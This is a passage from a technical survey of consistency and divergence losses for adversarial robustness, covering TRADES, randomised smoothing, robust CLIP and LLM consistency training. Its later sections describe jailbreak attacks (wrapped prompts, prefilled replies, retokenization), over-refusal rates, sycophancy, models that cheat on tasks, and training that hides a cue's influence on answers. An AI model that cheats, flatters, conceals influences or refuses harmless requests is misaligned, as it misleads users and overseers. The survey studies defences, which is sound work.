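The unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 5.7 points and its robust accuracy by 7.7. Most of this gain depends on the labels supplied by the first network, because using the extra images only in a consistency term raised robust accuracy by just 1.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8. Even with self-training, the clean accuracy of TRADES was still 5.5 points below that of ordinary training.

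Making models robust to rotations and small shifts of the image did not lower clean accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under a grid of these transformations from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes poor robust generalisation to a shortage of data. Its evidence is certified accuracy, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, so attacks that missed adversarial examples cannot have inflated the results.

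### Do image classes overlap?

How well the stripes model photographs depends on how close the classes are. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and any training image of another class.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

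An attacker can make two images identical only if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation budget. All four distances are well above that limit. The training sets are also separated, except for a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever classes lie at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an input by no more than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels is about 54 brightness levels apart. An image moved by 8 levels is still within 8 levels of its own class and at least 46 from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The classifier's scores also change slowly around each image, a property called local Lipschitzness.

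The theorem requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but a learner sees only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution. The separation test is also easy to pass. Two unrelated photographs, whatever they show, nearly always differ by more than 16 levels in at least one of their 3,072 values, so even a dataset with shuffled labels would probably pass, except for any near-duplicates.

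The result therefore rules out one reason why robustness would have to reduce accuracy on these datasets, but it does not show that a network can learn the perfect classifier. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, partly because TRADES and similar methods did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed that gap for TRADES and improved both its clean and robust test accuracy.

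The explanations can hold for different images. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people misread about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, so something like the stripes may apply to those. People could still recognise the label in the rest, so better training should reduce the drop in accuracy there.

Combining two networks gives further evidence that much of the drop in clean accuracy is avoidable. MixedNUTS, listed on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of an accurate ResNet-152 and a robust WRN-70-16 without further training. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network, also a WRN-70-16. The mixture gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.86 points of robust accuracy, a far better trade-off than any β in the tables above gives.

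### Loss, data and scale compared

The next table compares the effect of changing the loss with the effects of other changes. The squared-error row and the figures for generated images come from Pang and colleagues, and the unlabelled-image row comes from the self-training experiments. The rest are differences between RobustBench entries. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack except where marked.

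| Change | Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL to squared error | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.03 | +0.30 |
| KL to Improved KL | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 20 million generated images | −0.28 | +0.42 |
| KL to Improved KL | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10, 50 million generated images | +1.27 | +0.35 |
| Weight perturbation | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +0.44 | +3.09 |
| Weight perturbation | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, extra images | −1.44 | +0.51 |
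| 500,000 unlabelled images | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +5.7 | +7.7 (PGD) |
| One million generated images | CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | +1.65 | +6.44 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100, 50 million generated images | +2.64 | +3.84 |

Before each update, weight perturbation moves the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss. This favours weights around which the loss is flat. It gains 3.09 points over the original TRADES network and 1.86 points over the better-trained TRADES network in the ARoW experiments, which reached 54.31%. The rows for weight perturbation and generated images compare networks from different papers, whose training recipes also differ in other ways.

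Even with that uncertainty, data has a much larger effect than the divergence. The quality of generated training images matters as well as their number. With a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs, 100 million generated images gave 66.10% robust accuracy in 2021, while 50 million from a better diffusion model gave 70.69% in 2023. Clean accuracy rose from 88.74% to 93.25%.

Robust accuracy improves less with each increase in model size. With a million generated images, going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 added 3.47 points on CIFAR-10, and going from there to a WRN-106-16 added only 0.38.

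Progress without extra data has also come mostly from changes other than the loss. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) charts the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. TRADES raised it from 44.04% to 53.08%, and early stopping then raised it to 53.42%. Augmentation later brought it to 60.07%, and a new architecture reached 61.10% with 147 million parameters instead of 267 million. The early-stopping result used PGD-AT on a somewhat larger network, which also suggests that the gain credited to TRADES did not strictly require its loss.

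### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, the CIFAR leaders on RobustBench both used the KL version of TRADES. The ImageNet figures come from the benchmark's code page, which Croce and colleagues maintain.

| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | TRADES with KL, β = 5 |
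| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% | TRADES with KL |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% | Not listed |

The leaderboard does not record training losses, so the ImageNet ranking is no evidence for or against KL. The top entry, MIMIR, is named after masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, and uses Swin-L, a large vision transformer. It leads the next entry, also a Swin-L, by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 images in the standard ImageNet evaluation. Scale matters more here too, since the runner-up's developers reached 56.16% with the smaller Swin-B and 59.56% with Swin-L.

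The CIFAR-10 network with the highest AutoAttack score loses first place under an adapted attack. MeanSparse adds an operator to the Bartoldson network after training, which raises its AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the operator lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the adapted attack lowers accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network. The operator's apparent gains were larger than most of those from changing the divergence.

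The top entry on the leaderboard uses KL, but this doesn't show that KL is the best divergence. The one close comparison near the top slightly favours Improved KL, and nobody has entered a network of the leader's size trained with Improved KL.

### What TRADES costs on medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training can still greatly reduce accuracy outside the standard benchmarks. They trained a WRN-16-8 on five sets of small medical images, using TRADES with β = 5 and perturbations of up to 4/255. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. The corrupted images have blur, noise, changed contrast and similar defects.

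| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Ordinary | 88.55% | About 0% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | TRADES | 76.08% | 57.45% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | Ordinary | 82.90% | About 0% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | TRADES | 72.60% | 59.00% | 60.90% |

Across all five datasets, TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points and reached 57% to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Mouton and colleagues attribute the drop to patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, like the faint features in the earlier example.

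One experiment tested whether fragile patterns are useful by altering each training image so that an ordinary network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then relabelling it as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these images still reached 59.24% accuracy on the original PathMNIST test images, where guessing would give 11%. The fragile patterns must therefore carry real information, which adversarial training discourages the network from using.

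The study tuned learning rates and batch sizes carefully but used TRADES at a single β, so it does not show how much of the drop in accuracy a smaller β or another loss would avoid. It also did not test whether more images would help.

On corrupted images, TRADES did better than ordinary training on four of the five datasets. The ordinary networks were trained without augmentation aimed at these corruptions, and such augmentation could have narrowed the gap. On CIFAR-10, the benefit depends on the corruption. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, one large adversarially trained network reaches 82.82% accuracy and an ordinary one 73.46%. In heavy fog, though, Croce and colleagues report 74.4% for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones.

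## Which distances are used outside image classification?

The choice of distance depends mainly on what the model outputs. Researchers mostly use KL divergence or cross-entropy for probabilities, including a language model's next-word probabilities. They usually use squared or cosine distance for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent inputs) and other internal vectors. Results are hard to compare because few studies test several distances under equal conditions and there is no agreed perturbation budget for text.

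### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing still classifies images, but it replaces a single prediction with a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose the network picks the right class with probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can then change the outcome of the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This certified radius grows as more of the noisy copies are assigned to the right class. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

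Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, train on noisy copies with ordinary cross-entropy and add the term

λ · E[ CE( F̂(x), F(x + δ) ) ]

where δ is the noise, F gives the network's probabilities and F̂(x) is their average over the noise. Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate it. The term equals KL(F̂‖F) plus the entropy of F̂. If the two copies receive the predictions of the running example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the average is (0.55, 0.35, 0.1). The term is then 0.983, and all but 0.057 of that is entropy.

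The entropy part favours confident average predictions. In tests on MNIST, KL alone and squared error also improved certified robustness, but less than cross-entropy did, and at high weights they often pushed predictions close to uniform. Like KL alone, the KL term in TRADES does not favour confident predictions.

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a correct vote and a certified radius of at least the stated size. Misclassified images count as zero in the average radius. SmoothAdv runs adversarial training on the smoothed classifier.

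| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Average radius | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 0.525 | 4.6 |
| Noise and consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 0.737 | 8.7 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 0.717 | 23.1 |

Although the consistency term uses no attack, it matches tuned adversarial training in little more than a third of the time. Stability training, which compares noisy predictions with the clean one, reached an average radius of only 0.521. Jeong and Shin attribute this low radius to the requirement that the network also classify the clean image well, which is unnecessary when the final prediction is a vote over noisy copies.

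### Image-text models

CLIP maps images and captions into one embedding space. It classifies an image by finding the class description, such as "a photo of a cat", whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Larger models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder as a fixed component. A robust encoder should therefore work for all these uses without retraining the other components.

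In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the encoder φ with a loss they call FARE:

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The loss needs no labels. It also needs no separate clean term, because the perturbation budget includes the unperturbed input, so the same distance keeps clean embeddings close to the originals.

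An earlier method, TeCoA, minimised cross-entropy over the ImageNet class names on attacked images. Schlarmann and colleagues object that this fits the encoder to those names and can distort its embeddings for everything else. They add that cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, which LLaVA uses. A KL term between CLIP's class probabilities would have both weaknesses, since it needs a list of names and the probabilities come from cosines. Squared distance avoids both and still protects classification, because if the embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖. For an embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the change is at most 0.1.

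The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks, with the encoders trained at a budget of 4/255.

| Image encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE scores higher than TeCoA in every column, though its clean score is 11.2 points below the original CLIP's. FARE and TeCoA differ in their use of labels and their targets as well as their distance, so the table does not isolate the effect of squared distance.

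### Retrieval embeddings

Image search needs embeddings that place pictures of the same thing close together, including kinds of thing that were absent from training. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, trained networks on 100 bird species and tested them on 100 others. The clean term of TRADES cannot carry over, because the position of a class in the embedding space emerges only during training and so there is no fixed label to compare with. Ke replaces that term with a metric loss:

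L(F(x), F(x⁺), F(x⁻)) + λ · D(F(x′), F(x))

F gives the embedding, and D is a loss between two embeddings. x⁺ is an image of the same class as x, and x⁻ is an image of another class. L is low when x is close to x⁺ and far from x⁻. The experiments use a version of L that compares each image with a learned representative of each class.

The table shows how often the nearest image belongs to the right class, on clean images and under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

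| Training | Birds, clean | Birds, PGD | Clothing, clean | Clothing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric loss only | 53.27% | 7.16% | 60.97% | 16.25% |
| Adapted PGD-AT | 53.24% | 17.98% | 57.29% | 38.06% |
| Adapted TRADES | 55.87% | 10.81% | 63.37% | 11.36% |
| Ke's ensemble | 52.78% | 24.02% | 58.69% | 43.16% |

On clothing, the adapted TRADES is less robust than no defence. Ke suggests that the moving target makes training unstable, but the adapted PGD-AT also uses the network's own embedding as its target and does much better. A low λ would also explain high clean accuracy with little robustness, so these results are weak evidence against TRADES for retrieval. The ensemble's lead is also uncertain, because it combines its networks through a vote that has no gradient, which can hinder PGD. However, its individual networks also beat the other defences.

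### Perturbing word embeddings

Words cannot change by a small amount, so Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, perturb the embeddings of the words. They fine-tune a pretrained language model on a specific task with the loss

task loss + λ · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of [ KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) + KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) ) ]

The method uses the symmetrised KL when the output is class probabilities and squared difference when it is a single number. Like virtual adversarial training, it aims to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Its perturbation budget is 0.00001, with one attack step. If perturbations this small barely change the predictions, the symmetrised KL acts like forward KL with twice the weight.

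SMART raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a much larger set of the same kind. SMART also penalises the divergence between the model's current predictions and those of its previous version, so the gains cannot be attributed to the consistency term alone.

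### From one prediction to a whole response

A chat model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The KL divergence between its responses to two prompts is the sum of the KL divergences at each token. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) penalises KL(perturbed‖clean) in this way for models that read both images and text. According to the paper, the sum is exact only when averaged over partial responses that the model generates from the perturbed prompt. Scoring a stored response instead gives a substitute for the exact divergence.

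PPCL, a baseline in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compares two responses by averaging the model's probabilities over all the tokens of each and taking the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the averages. Averaging discards word order, so if the model is sure of every token, "Paris, not Rome" and "Rome, not Paris" have a divergence of zero. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation* (2026) raises the related problem that a response can stay similar overall while changing one critical name or conclusion.

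A harmful response can also become many times more likely while the divergence stays small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) explains that, by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a harmful response can change by at most √(KL/2), which is ten percentage points for a divergence of 0.02. If a perturbation raises that probability from 0.01% to 2% and changes nothing else, harm becomes 200 times as likely, but forward KL is just under 0.02. Reverse KL is 0.086, over four times as large, because it weights each response by its probability under the perturbed prompt. This is a reason to consider reverse KL for rare failures, although forward KL corrects confident mistakes in image classifiers more strongly.

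### Consistency training against sycophancy and harmful requests

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts: a clean prompt, which is a plain request, and a wrapped prompt, which adds text that should not affect the response. The added text might be the user's own wrong answer, which a sycophantic model tends to accept, or text designed to make the model fulfil a harmful request. The wrapped prompts come from a prepared collection, so training does not search for the worst case.

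They compare two losses. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method, samples a response y from the initial model on the clean prompt and then minimises

−log π(y | wrapped prompt)

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to y. Averaged over sampled responses, this equals KL(clean‖wrapped) plus a constant. BCT is therefore forward KL with the clean prediction detached.

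Activation consistency training (ACT), their new method, minimises

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

averaged over layers and token positions. Here h is the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the network reads and updates, and h₀ comes from the initial model. A preliminary experiment motivated this choice. Overwriting the wrapped prompt's activations with the clean ones raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49% to 86% in the small model Gemma 2 2B. ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching all positions made training diverge.

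The harmless requests in the table resemble harmful ones, so they test whether a model refuses too much.

| Model | Training | Avoids sycophancy | Fulfils harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
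| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1% | 56.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5% | 11.0% | 89.4% |

BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy by similar amounts. BCT prevents far more harmful responses, but it also makes the models refuse more harmless requests. In Gemma 3 4B, training to reduce one distance did little to reduce the other, as BCT increased the distance between activations and ACT barely reduced the cross-entropy.

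As in TRADES, the clean response can be a bad target. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused when they were unwrapped. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied both methods to models first trained to misbehave. In models that cheated to score well on tasks, ACT cut the cheating rate by 55.2 percentage points and BCT by 48.5. In sycophantic models, ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, though BCT's effect varied widely between runs. These models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so training them to match their clean responses spread the sycophancy.

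*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes another side effect of matching entire responses. A clean response never mentions the added cue, so BCT also trains the model not to mention it. On questions where the cue still changed the answer, BCT-trained models acknowledged the cue less often, which makes its influence harder to detect.

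Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. Let p be its rate on the wrapped prompt and r its rate on the clean one. Each response to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

−(p − r) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. If the model accepts the user's wrong answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, accepting earns −0.21 and not accepting earns 0.14. On average, these rewards reduce the squared difference between the two rates. On kinds of cue absent from training, the method reduced sycophancy at least as much as BCT and largely preserved mentions of the cue. It needs far more computation per question, with 128 sampled responses to each prompt.

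### Cosine distance and Jensen–Shannon on internal states

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) matches two other internal quantities. For the hidden values of the network's feed-forward layers, it uses cosine distance, which did best in a test on Gemma 3 4B. Training with cosine distance lowered the model's rate of biased answers from 53.2% to 7.0%, while training with squared distance lowered it to 16.4%.

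Squared distance between vectors scaled to length one lowered the rate only to 35.8%. Discarding magnitude, the cause Gautam and colleagues propose, cannot explain the gap between this result and that of cosine distance, which also discards magnitude. For vectors of length one, squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the gap must come from the scale of the loss or another implementation detail. Comparing divergences at a fixed β has the same problem.

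They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These weights are probabilities, and many are exactly zero because a token cannot draw on later ones. The zeros can make KL infinite, but Jensen–Shannon stays finite. They chose it from seven candidates because its training curve was smooth, which doesn't show that it changes behaviour more than the others would.

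Some attacks supply the first words of the model's reply. Distances between activations on the prompt can't help against these attacks, because the prompt comes before the supplied words and its activations are the same with or without them. Gautam and colleagues instead use the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions after the supplied words and its next-token prediction after the clean prompt. In two models, this removed all of the increase in compliance caused by such attacks.

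### Staying close to the original model

Language-model training often includes a second KL term that is easy to confuse with the consistency term:

- **Consistency:** KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) compares one model's predictions on two inputs.
- **Anchor:** KL( f(x) ‖ f₀(x) ) compares the trained model f with the original f₀ on one harmless input.

The anchor preserves the model's ordinary abilities but does not by itself make it robust, because a model that never changes has an anchor loss of zero and keeps all its weaknesses.

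*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses KL as an anchor, without a consistency term. The attack runs PGD on the activations, within an ℓ2 limit, to make a harmful response more likely. The training loss then favours a refusal over the harmful response under that perturbation, while the KL term keeps predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's. On Llama 3 8B, compared with refusal training alone, the full method, which also perturbs word embeddings, reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the start of the reply from 13.5% to 6.8%. It reduced the success rate of an automated search for persuasive prompts from 14.3% to 3.3%, but also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 63.9% to 61.3%.

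Too strong an anchor can undo some of the benefit of robustness training. Gautam and colleagues' attention method reduced biased answers by 99%, but by only 56% when they added a heavy anchor.

FARE compares the new encoder's output on the attacked image with the original encoder's output on the clean one, and uses this single distance both to make the encoder robust and to preserve its original behaviour. BCT and ACT also take their targets from the initial model, but they compare it with the trained model only on wrapped prompts, so they do not directly preserve the initial model's responses to other inputs.

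### Testing without an agreed budget

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget of 8/255 defines the worst case. Text has no comparable limit. A wrapper around a prompt can add hundreds of words, and no norm separates additions that should change the response from those that should not.

Changes to activations can be measured with a norm, but each study sets its own limit on their size. Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by searching over settings and perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used an ℓ2 limit of 6.0 on the word embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. The same limit can allow a large change in one layer and only a small one in another. Some perturbed activations may correspond to no possible text, and a real prompt can move activations beyond the limit, so robustness within the limit doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks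 written in words.

Researchers instead report success rates on collections of known attacks. Irpan and colleagues used 1,068 attacked prompts for the harmful-request column above, including kinds of attack that were in training and kinds that were not. The 2.9% for Gemini applies to that collection, and an attacker who adapts to the model could do better. Judging a response is also less certain than checking a class label. On responses chosen to be hard to judge, their automated judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time about harmful responses and 79% about refusals of harmless requests.

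Splitting the same string into different tokens is one text perturbation that can be defined exactly. A string can be split in exponentially many ways, but models are normally trained on only one of them. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, train models to respond consistently across these splits. The correct response stays the same because the text does, and they prove that re-splitting only the prompt does not change the training optimum. The trained models resisted attacks based on unusual splits better but lost some benchmark accuracy. Whether they also resisted other attacks depended on the training objective.
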